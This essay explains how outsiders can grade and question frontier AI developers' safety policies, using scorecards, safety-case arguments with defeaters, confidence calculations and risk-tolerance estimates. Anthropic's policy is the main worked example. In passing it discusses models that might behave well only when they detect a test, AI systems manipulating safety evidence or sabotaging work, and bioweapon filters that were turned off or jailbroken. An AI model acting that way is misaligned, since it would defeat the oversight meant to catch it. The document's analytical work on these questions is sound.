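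Alaga and colleagues recommend grading the seven criteria because grading all 21 indicators will often take too long, but a grade for a whole criterion can mislead an assessor by hiding a weak indicator. A policy that sets out its rules clearly and completely but gives no reasons for them could still earn a decent grade for transparency. A developer that pays for annual implementation audits but never shows its reasoning to an outside expert could still earn a decent grade for external scrutiny. An assessor who wants to know whether a policy is justified should grade rationales and expert review separately, alongside credibility and robustness.

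For Anthropic's insider rule from May 2025, the company's published argument about jailbreaks and theft would score well on rationales and, for the weapons threshold, reasonably well on causal pathways. It would score badly on empirical evidence because it included no figures. An assessor who looked only at transparency would miss that weakness.

### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. One is a survey in which independent experts grade each criterion and give their reasons, and the organizer reports the average. Ideally, more than 20 experts would take part, but Alaga and colleagues doubt that so many qualified people will usually have the time.

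An average can hide a disagreement that an assessor needs to see. If ten graders give a policy an A for credibility and ten give it an F, the average falls between C and D. The graders may disagree about one factual assumption, such as how quickly a stolen model would spread, which the assessor could investigate. The organizer should therefore publish the spread of grades and the graders' reasons as well as the average.

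A Delphi study is designed to bring out such disagreements. Participants first fill in the survey. They then see the combined grades and an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and revise their grades if they wish. A Delphi study takes longer than a survey, and participants may defer to the most eminent person instead of the best argument. An assessor should be wary if the grades converge after the workshop but the written reasons don't change.

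In an audit, the graders see confidential documents and can interview staff or watch safety tests. Alaga and colleagues think this is particularly useful for credibility and all three adherence criteria, which the public text covers least. An audit depends on the developer cooperating and not interfering. The survey is the only one of the three methods that outsiders can easily run on public text alone.

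### Combining the grades

Readers of a scorecard want one overall grade, and Alaga and colleagues advise against giving them one. A policy with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not, in their view, deserve praise, but a reader who averages the seven grades would think it quite good. In a footnote they suggest multiplying the categories instead:

overall = (w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

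A policy that scores 0.2 for effectiveness and 1 for each of the other two criteria has an average score of 0.73, while the product of its scores is 0.2. The product is more accurate, because an ineffective policy will achieve little even if it is followed perfectly.

The weights in the formula, however, have no effect on the ranking. Multiplied together, w₁, w₂ and w₃ give a single constant, and it is the same constant for every policy. If an assessor doubles the weight on effectiveness, every policy's score doubles and the order stays as it was. To make effectiveness count for more, she has to use exponents:

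overall = effectivenessᵃ × adherenceᵇ × assuranceᶜ

Suppose policy X scores 0.4 for effectiveness and 0.9 for both adherence and assurance, while policy Y scores 0.7 for effectiveness, 0.6 for adherence and 0.7 for assurance. Multiplying the three scores puts X ahead, at 0.324 to 0.294. Squaring effectiveness before multiplying puts Y ahead, at 0.206 to 0.130.

Multiplying the grades has problems too. If an F is worth zero, a policy with one F ties with a policy that has seven. Assurance also fits the formula less well than the other two categories. A secretive developer that strictly follows an excellent policy would reduce risk a great deal but still score close to zero. That score would fairly reflect how much the public should trust the developer, but not how much danger it creates. A simpler rule would be to publish the grades separately and cap the overall grade at the effectiveness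 grade.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

Alaga and colleagues proposed their rubric without applying it to real policies. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, built a different one and applied it to all twelve companies that had published policies after the Seoul summit. The March 2026 version of their study uses 65 criteria. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

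The criteria adapt risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against stated limits, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. The possible scores are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, where 0% means the policy doesn't mention the matter. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

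Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its policy. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check each of G42's scores.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the weight given to each group of criteria. OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scored higher on safeguards and much higher on governance (49% to 35%). Governance counts for 25% of the total, and OpenAI would come first if it counted for less than about 19%. The two policies are probably too close to rank, and the group scores are more informative than the order.

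#### The peer ceiling

Low totals may lead readers to object that the standard is unrealistic. Stelling and colleagues themselves call their benchmark aspirational, because nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices. To show what is already possible, they calculate a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each of the 65 criteria and combining these scores using the normal weights.

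Suppose there are only two criteria, weighted equally. One company scores 90% on capability thresholds and 10% on audits, so it averages 50%. Another scores 25% on capability thresholds and 50% on audits, so it averages 37.5%. The peer ceiling is the average of the best scores on each criterion, 90% and 50%. That makes it 70%, higher than either company's average.

The real ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks ordinarily have both, so a developer would have trouble arguing that it can't. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has yet written down a good method for it.

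The peer ceiling is useful for answering the claim that no company could be expected to make a particular commitment. If one company has already made it, the others should explain why they haven't. But the ceiling measures what companies are willing to write, which may differ from what they do. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its policy to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The ceiling is also probably somewhat too high, because the best of twelve scores tends to be one where the graders were generous, and adding a thirteenth company could only raise it or leave it unchanged.

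#### Risks left out without a reason

SaferAI's findings on excluded risks are the most relevant to whether a policy is justified. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Most don't explain why they chose those and left out others, such as large-scale manipulation. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting why they excluded a risk.

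OpenAI and Meta come closer than most, because they publish tests that a risk must pass before they will track it. Meta, for instance, tracks a risk only if nobody could currently cause the harm without general-purpose AI. But neither company says which test each excluded risk fails, so readers can't check whether the companies applied their tests correctly.

Cohere does give a reason for leaving out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI systems copying themselves. In its view, research on the likelihood of these risks is immature and often lacks clear threat models. An assessor can check whether Cohere has described the research fairly. She should also object that a shortage of good studies is not evidence that a danger is small, especially when developers are best placed to run those studies. Cohere still scored no more than 10% on the criterion, so an assessor who read only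 the score would miss its argument.

A policy's total score can show very little about how well the developer justified it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's scores and weights from July 2025. Justifying exclusions made up half of a section worth 40% of a group worth 25%, or 5% of the total. A company that explained every exclusion perfectly would therefore score only five points more than an otherwise identical company that explained none. SaferAI gave credit elsewhere for other kinds of justification, such as reasons for thresholds, but a reader who cares about reasons has to look up those criteria separately.

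#### Presence and quality

SaferAI's method scores whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. This is its main limit, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge it. A developer can earn a high mark for defining a capability threshold, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach it. It can earn another for promising an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack the expertise. No company in the study scored above 25% on defining the greatest risk it would accept, but a company could raise its score by publishing a clear limit that was far too lenient.

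SaferAI's scores are easier to verify than judgments of whether a commitment would work, which Alaga and colleagues ask for under credibility. Two people who search a policy for a commitment will usually agree on whether it is there, and a third can check the quotation. Judging whether the commitment would work requires scarce expertise, and people may well disagree, but it matters more than whether the policy contains the commitment.

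Stelling and colleagues expect that a policy that scores high on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics like that of Alaga and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested this, and there is reason to doubt that it holds for credibility, because a policy writer could add a paragraph for each item on the checklist without running any new experiments. SaferAI's work is better used as an index, in which an assessor can look up the quotations on thresholds for all twelve companies and then judge the reasoning.

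#### The version scored

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% doesn't apply to the current one. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, a substantial rewrite, on 24 February 2026, after the scoring had closed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, not on Anthropic alone. The score for version 2.2 didn't cover that argument, so someone would have to assess it separately.

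Scores can also change while the policy stays the same. OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025. SaferAI gave it 27% for identifying risks on the July 2025 sheet and 32% in the later study, so the five-point rise probably came from the graders or their criteria. The total scores look steadier. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives July 2025 totals of 35% for Anthropic and 22% for Meta, and each was one point lower in the later study. Still, a difference of a few points between two companies, or between two years, deserves little attention.

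### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Both sets of scores can be right because they measure different things.

SaferAI looked only at the text of each policy. Meta described in more detail how an attack might unfold and committed more firmly to monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind often qualified its commitments with phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Stein-Perlman looked at each company as a whole, including its safety research. Google DeepMind has done a great deal of that research, which counts in its favour but is no reason to think that its thresholds are set at the right level. SaferAI's narrower comparison is the relevant one for assessing a policy, but a one-point lead is too small to show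 that Meta's policy is better.

Absolute scores vary even more. Before the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices that the UK government had suggested, and the best company met 82% of them. Two and a half years later, the best company in SaferAI's ratings scored 34%. The Cambridge researchers used an easier standard and looked at different documents, so comparing the two scores does not show how much policies changed. They also put their spreadsheet online so that readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed, which more scorecards should do.

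### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the best-known of these scorecards and contains the most useful recent rescoring of safety policies. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

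One of the six domains covers safety policies. Its indicators and much of the evidence came from SaferAI, but the Institute's own experts did the grading. They graded newer versions of several policies than Stelling and colleagues had, including Anthropic's version 3.2, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2, all from April 2026.

| | SaferAI's study, policy text | AI Safety Index, safety policy | AI Safety Index, overall |
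|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta here, even in the domain about policies. The newer versions may explain this, or the experts may have valued different things. The Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each expert decides what matters most. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether Meta's C− reflects broad agreement or a split between a B and an F.

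The experts did criticize the policies' reasoning. In the separate domain on risk assessment, one complained that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly, with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". SaferAI, a different grader, had made a matching finding on exclusions from earlier evidence. The experts also found that thresholds were rarely quantitative, which leaves the public unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

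The Index can grade a company's safety policy even if the company hasn't published one. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published none and still received a D−, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. xAI, which has published one, received a D. The difference between these grades can't come from comparing the reasons in the companies' policies, since only xAI has a published policy.

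The overall grade is an even weaker measure of whether a policy is justified, because the policy domain makes up only a sixth of it. The information-sharing domain includes indicators for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A developer could do neither and still have good reasons for its thresholds. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns customers that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs, and recommends using them to compare how suppliers are run.

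Averaging the domains lets a high grade in one offset a low grade in another, which is the drawback that worried Alaga and colleagues. For example, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps to offset its D+ for existential safety, the domain about controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Multiplying the grades instead would erase differences between companies. Six of the nine got an F for existential safety, and if an F counted as zero, all six would score zero overall. Meta, with an average of 1.32, would then tie with Mistral, with 0.33.

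Letter grades can also make small changes in the Index look larger than they are. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. It now scores 2.28 and gets a C in the Institute's table. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C, although one passage of the Institute's report still gives OpenAI a C+. A drop of 0.03 on a scale that goes up to 4.3 is hardly a change. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is more likely to be real.

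Anthropic's grade for its policy rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, even though one expert wrote that the company's retreat on its commitments had undermined policies across the industry. By the second edition, the panel had gained a member and Anthropic had published another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the experts read together with the policy. We can't tell from the grade alone whether it rose because of better reasoning, more material to grade or a different mix of graders.

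### Using the entries instead of the total

Some scorecard makers have doubts about the numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman writes that he doesn't "feel great about" his own and mostly sees the site as a collection of information, though he thinks the numbers are much better than nothing. A reader of his post asked what a score of 100%, 50%, or 37% would mean, which is a fair question for every scorecard. Anthropic's 34% is a weighted average of how fully its policy's text covers 65 topics. It doesn't mean that the policy removes 34% of the risk or has a 34% chance of being adequate.

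The individual entries are much easier to interpret. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026 and the Index appears twice a year, but AI Lab Watch dates from September 2025, so an assessor should first check that an entry refers to the policy now in force. She can then turn each low score into a question for the developer. For example, "10% for justifying exclusions" becomes "Why does your policy not cover manipulation, and which of your own tests does it fail?" She should ask about high scores too. If a company has full marks for defining a threshold, for instance, she should ask what evidence led it to set the threshold there.

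## Laying out the developer's argument

Scorecards produce a long list of questions for a developer, but they don't show which answers matter most. If Anthropic can't say how much help counts as "significant", the wording may just be loose, or the whole case for releasing its models may depend on the answer. An assessor can find out which by rewriting the policy as a step-by-step argument and checking what each step depends on. Engineers in other industries write such arguments in a document called a safety case.

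### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety later adopted them. Typically the operator writes the case and a regulator looks for faults in it.

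*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) adapts the method to AI systems and divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model doesn't help people carry out cyberattacks". Evidence is a test result or other observation. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or narrow claims to a broad one. The writer keeps splitting a broad claim until each part is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. The claim "our filter prevents misuse", for example, splits into three: the filter runs on every conversation, it recognizes dangerous requests, and attackers can't reliably disguise those requests. A developer could support the first with traffic logs but would need experiments for the other two.

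AI developers often publish evidence and claims without the argument between them, as the Oxford comparison of company policies found with test scores.

A defeater is a reason that would invalidate a step in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types. Suppose a developer claims that novices can't get past its filter, and cites a contest in which nobody did. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a novice who got past the filter last month. An undermining defeater is a fault in the evidence, such as organizers who recorded partial successes as failures. An undercutting defeater is a reason that the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim. If the contestants had only a weekend, their failure shows little about an attacker with six months. Outsiders are often well placed to find undercutting defeaters,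 because they can do so without disputing any figure the developer publishes.

An unanswered defeater doesn't by itself invalidate a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an example safety case and treats all but one of the open ones as places that need more evidence or argument. The exception is that continued use of AI agents may change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways, which better evidence or arguments can't resolve, according to the table. An assessor should list such defeaters separately, since another test from the developer wouldn't resolve them.

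### Turning a policy into steps

Unlike a safety case, which is about a particular system, a policy also covers models that don't exist yet. The claim to reconstruct is therefore that if the developer does what the policy requires, the risk from its models will stay acceptable. The argument for that claim usually has six steps.

1. Threat model: certain people could cause a certain harm by certain routes, and no other route matters much.
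2. Capability threshold: a model below this level wouldn't help them enough to need stronger safeguards.
3. Test: the developer will find out when a model reaches the level.
4. Safeguard: above the level, these measures will prevent most of the harm the model would otherwise make possible.
5. Residual risk: the remaining risk is about this large.
6. Acceptability: a risk of that size is acceptable.

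The assessor should write each step of the argument as a sentence that could be false. For example, she should replace "robust safeguards", which can't be false, with a claim like "the filter blocks nearly all attempts by novices". She then sorts the steps into stated, implied and missing. A step is implied if the developer never wrote it down but the conclusion fails without it. To find implied steps, she can suppose that something the developer takes for granted is untrue and check whether the conclusion still follows. A step is missing if the argument needs it and she can't work out from the text what the developer would say.

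The assessor should reconstruct the best version of the argument that the text allows and, if possible, send it to the developer for correction. Refuting a weak version that nobody at the company believes would waste everyone's time.

The material is often spread across several documents. Anthropic promises that its risk reports will cover how it chooses threat models, what its models can do, how effective its safeguards are, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. This list closely follows the six steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 also numbers the main claims in its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful goals of its own. One of them is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which developers can easily leave unstated.

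### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy suits this exercise because the company built its industry-wide recommendations around arguments. Earlier versions listed the controls each future capability level would require, but Anthropic came to find such lists "overly rigid". It concedes that under the new approach, developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like.

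One threshold covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons. Like CBRN-3 in version 2.2, it concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and specifies a serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make "a strong argument" that individual users and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing the model's weights. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges.

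| Step | Stated | Implied | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | People with basic training misuse a product or steal the weights | No other route adds much risk | How many people might try, and how often they would succeed |
| Capability threshold | The model can "significantly help" them | Less capable models don't need these safeguards | How much help is significant, and compared with what |
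| Test | Anthropic can't yet specify its tests in advance | Anthropic will notice when a model crosses | A result that would settle which side a model is on |
| Safeguard | Filters, access controls, attack exercises and security against theft | The filters run wherever someone could misuse the model | How often they may fail, and for how long |
| Residual risk | Users and small teams don't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe | Anthropic can detect an increase that matters | A figure, or a method for estimating one |
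| Acceptability | A risk report explains whether the benefits justify the risk | Anthropic may weigh them on other people's behalf | A level of risk at which Anthropic would stop |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 fills some of these gaps. The company's evaluations showed that Claude Opus 4.6, which had ASL-3 protections, knew a great deal of biology and chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4, which had only the lighter ASL-2 protections, was noticeably weaker. The company rated the overall risk from this threat as "very low but not negligible". It concluded that continuing to develop and deploy AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because doing so kept it in a position to do beneficial work. But that reason concerns the company as a whole and doesn't indicate how far the weapons risk could rise before that conclusion changed.

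One of the two most important gaps in the policy is the lack of a baseline for judging whether a model gives significant help. Version 2.2 defined significant help by comparison with what people could do using the online resources of 2023. The corresponding entry in version 3.4 has no baseline, although a footnote on novel weapons refers to the AI models of 2023. A developer could therefore compare its model with its rivals' current models and truthfully report little difference, even if the models together had made an attack much more likely.

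The other important gap is that a reader can't tell what Anthropic would do if the argument failed, for example if somebody found a lasting way around its weapons filters. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for this threshold continuously, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Its explicit promises to delay development apply only to models past the much higher threshold for automated AI research, and only in certain competitive situations. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

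### An implied step that failed

The implied claim about where the filters run turned out to be false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not cover the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them had no screening that would have stopped even the attackers this threshold is about. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

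Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed on those platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that no harm resulted, although it depends on what Sonnet 5 was able to spot.

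The February verdict was still poorly supported, because Anthropic reached it without considering these platforms. The company has since changed its February rating from very low to low, and it says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

No outsider could have known about the setting, but an assessor who had written down "the filters run wherever someone could misuse the model" would have had an obvious reason to ask in February which traffic the filters didn't cover. Evidence about the filters' strength doesn't answer that question. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. This supports the claim that Anthropic can find ways past an active filter, but it doesn't show whether the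 filter is on.

### When the developer gives no reason

If a developer gives no reason for a step, the assessor should record the step as unsupported, not as false, and ask for the reason. Anthropic may have an excellent baseline in an internal document. If the assessor writes that the threshold is wrong, she makes a claim she can't defend, and the company can refute it by producing that document. If she assumes that such a careful company must have had a reason, she is trusting the company instead of assessing its argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes the same distinction about another part of the February report. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which is different from finding the conclusion wrong.

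A useful record includes the question and what would follow from each possible answer. For the missing baseline, it might read, "This is unsupported. Does Anthropic compare its models with those of 2023 or with what rivals offer now? If with rivals, we need an estimate of the risk from all of them together." The assessor can decide which questions to ask first by assuming the worst plausible answer to each and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

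Developers sometimes have a good reason not to answer. Details of a weapons threat model, for example, could help an attacker. Anthropic reserves the right to redact such material, though it promises to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports. When a developer withholds its rationale for a step, the assessor should ask whether anyone independent has seen it. She should still record the step as unsupported because she can't read the rationale herself, even if a reviewer with access can mark it as supported.

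### How confidence falls along a chain

An argument can be weak even if every step looks strong. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in each of the five factual steps, from the threat model to the residual risk, and the steps are independent. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% confident in all five together, she would need to be about 98% confident in each. The sixth step is a judgement about what is acceptable, so it isn't part of this calculation.

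The 59% is the chance that the argument works, not the chance that the model is safe. If the test is faulty, the model may still be harmless, but the developer has lost its reason for thinking so.

Steps are rarely independent. If five steps each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that they all hold is 90% when a single mistake would break all five together, but only 50% when no two could fail at once, because the chances of failure then add up. An assessor who doesn't know how the steps are related can conclude only that the chance is between 50% and 90%.

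Dependence has the opposite effect on safeguards that back each other up. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, an attack gets past both 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same attacks, it gets past both 10% of the time, and the second filter adds nothing. Partial dependence also weakens the pair. If each filter still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from a shared switch that turns both off and the rest are independent, both fail about 5.3% of the time, more than five times as often as fully independent filters would. Anthropic's contractor platforms had a switch like this, which turned off both the filter that should have blocked an attack and the logs that might have caught it.

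A backup also strengthens only the step it supports. Adding a second, independent safeguard raises the safeguard step from 90% to 99%, but raises the whole chain only from 59% to 65%, because the other four steps are as doubtful as before.

Developers can also support one claim with several lines of evidence. In the August report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Each of its four supporting claims, taken alone, justifies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they could fail separately. But one relies on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones, and both could be misleading if models behave well only when they detect a test. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of testing as a limitation of its argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and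 Assessable Component* describes the same kind of problem in its example, where two claims rest on one testing method.

### Who has to prove what

If a step in the argument is still unsupported when the developer wants to release a model, either the developer must show that the risk is acceptable or its critics must show that it isn't. The developer is the better choice to carry this burden of proof because it has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests, and it gains from the release. Most of the people at risk have none of these advantages.

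The burden of proof doesn't have to require certainty. This answers an objection developers can raise, that nobody can prove a model safe, so a company with this burden could never release anything. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes evidence as giving some reason to believe a claim, which a defeater may override. Courts also work without certainty, and they require more confidence to convict someone than to settle most civil disputes, because a wrongful conviction is usually worse than a wrong civil judgment.

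A simple calculation shows how the required confidence should rise with the stakes. Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit B if the safety argument holds and an average net loss H if it fails. The average allows for the fact that many failures do no harm. If p is the probability that the argument holds, release is worthwhile on average only if

p > H / (H + B)

If the loss H is nine times the benefit B, the developer needs to be more than 90% confident. If H is 999 times B, it needs to be more than 99.9% confident. The five-step chain above, at 59%, would justify release only if H were less than about 1.4 times B. This calculation makes the large assumption that harms and benefits to different people can be measured on one scale, and how much risk is acceptable needs to be examined separately.

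*Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that early safety cases will mostly be inability arguments, which conclude that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. This is the easiest kind of argument to make, but it fails once a model can do that thing. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, and the methods for showing this are less well established. For known weapons, Anthropic's case for its most capable models already depends on its safeguards.

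Anthropic's policy partly reflects this rise. In version 3.4, the company accepts that a first argument about sabotage by AI systems may be relatively simple and rely heavily on the model's limited abilities if the risk is merely plausible. For models that could automate AI research, it calls for very high standards of evidence, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

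Anthropic has placed the burden of proof on itself in the past. In October 2024 it stopped relying on preset tests, partly because they could miss new risks, and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 followed from this rule. GovAI recounts that the first version of the policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 2.2 repeated the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without them.

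In version 3, Anthropic still wants developers to make the argument, but it no longer commits to stopping whenever its argument isn't strong enough. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a "strong argument" standard depends on trusting the company when it can change the document at any time. He is right about the current policy, since Anthropic's executives decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic seems to see the problem too, because it recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' arguments are good enough.

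### Confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raised this objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft are an example. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and all 14 people on board died, although the fleet had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case had missed the key dangers, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years.

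The same bias could easily affect an AI developer with a launch date. One remedy is to have someone argue the other side. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. It has also tried assigning critics. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with a review by two colleagues at Anthropic and an independent review by METR.

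Appointing a critic isn't enough. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, the defence company QinetiQ, had signed off the work without reading the main contractor's reports. A critic can also do the job well and change little. For its August risk report, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions and misleading statements in the draft. The Next Web reports that the review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the review and called the criticisms fair, but said it had not had time to address that criticism in more detail. An assessor should ask what the critic read, who could see the objections, and whether anyone had the power to delay the decision until the developer had answered them.

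Another remedy is to list defeaters before the evidence comes in. If a developer writes down in March that a jailbreak lasting more than a week would undo its safeguard step, it will have trouble dismissing one in June. But such a list contains only what its writers thought of, and Anthropic had not thought of its contractor platforms. Some entries should therefore come from people who didn't write the safety case, including staff who run the systems and know where the exceptions are.

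## Judging how much risk the policy accepts

A developer's argument ends with the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Two people can agree that a model adds a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to release it. An assessor has to find out how much risk the developer will accept, which risk managers call its risk tolerance, and what justifies that level.

Every developer of highly capable models accepts some risk, because the only sure way to avoid adding any is not to build them. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" has a risk tolerance, even if it never states one.

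### What companies say about their tolerance

Stelling and colleagues looked in each policy for the greatest risk the company would accept, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies at 22%, followed by OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%), and the other nine scored below 10%. Meta did best because it names outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These definitions cover severity but not likelihood, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of killing thousands of people or would insist on 1 in a million.

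None of the twelve developers described how it had arrived at a tolerance. Google DeepMind declined to set one for misalignment because it regarded its thresholds for that danger as exploratory. xAI scored 57% in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025) but later scored 13%. It replaced its draft policy with a final one in August 2025, so the fall may reflect a change in the text, stricter grading or both.

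Anthropic describes its risks in words. In February 2026 it rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and in August it rated the risk from misalignment "low". A reader can't tell from these ratings whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident than before about an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

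### Working out a tolerance that nobody has stated

A company that doesn't state how much risk it accepts still sets a level through its choice of thresholds and safeguards, and an assessor can work out that level from them. She should start with the most capable model that the policy allows the company to release without extra safeguards.

If 200 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 0.2%. The policy requires safeguards once a model gives "significant help". A model just below that threshold would add about 0.2 percentage points a year if "significant" means doubling each person's chance, and about 1.8 points if it means multiplying the chance by ten. Because the company hasn't defined "significant", the risk it accepts is uncertain by a factor of nine.

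She can do the same for a model above the threshold. A stronger model might raise each person's chance to 1 in 1,000 but have filters that stop 95% of people from getting any help. The ten who still get help would add about 1 percentage point a year to the risk. On the tenfold reading, the company accepts more risk from the weaker, unprotected model than from the stronger, protected one. The company should explain why or move the threshold.

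A policy's exclusions and its rules about when to stop also show how much risk the developer accepts. When Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, it accepted whatever risk of theft they posed. OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, barred the company from deploying a model that it still rated "high" risk after safeguards, but allowed it to keep developing one. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer treat this as a rare statement of how much risk a company would accept, and they think the amount is far too high. They were writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI extremely dangerous.

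An inferred tolerance is the assessor's estimate, so she should ask the developer, "Your rules seem to allow up to 1.8 percentage points a year. Is that what you intended?" If the developer rejects the figure, it has a good reason to supply its own.

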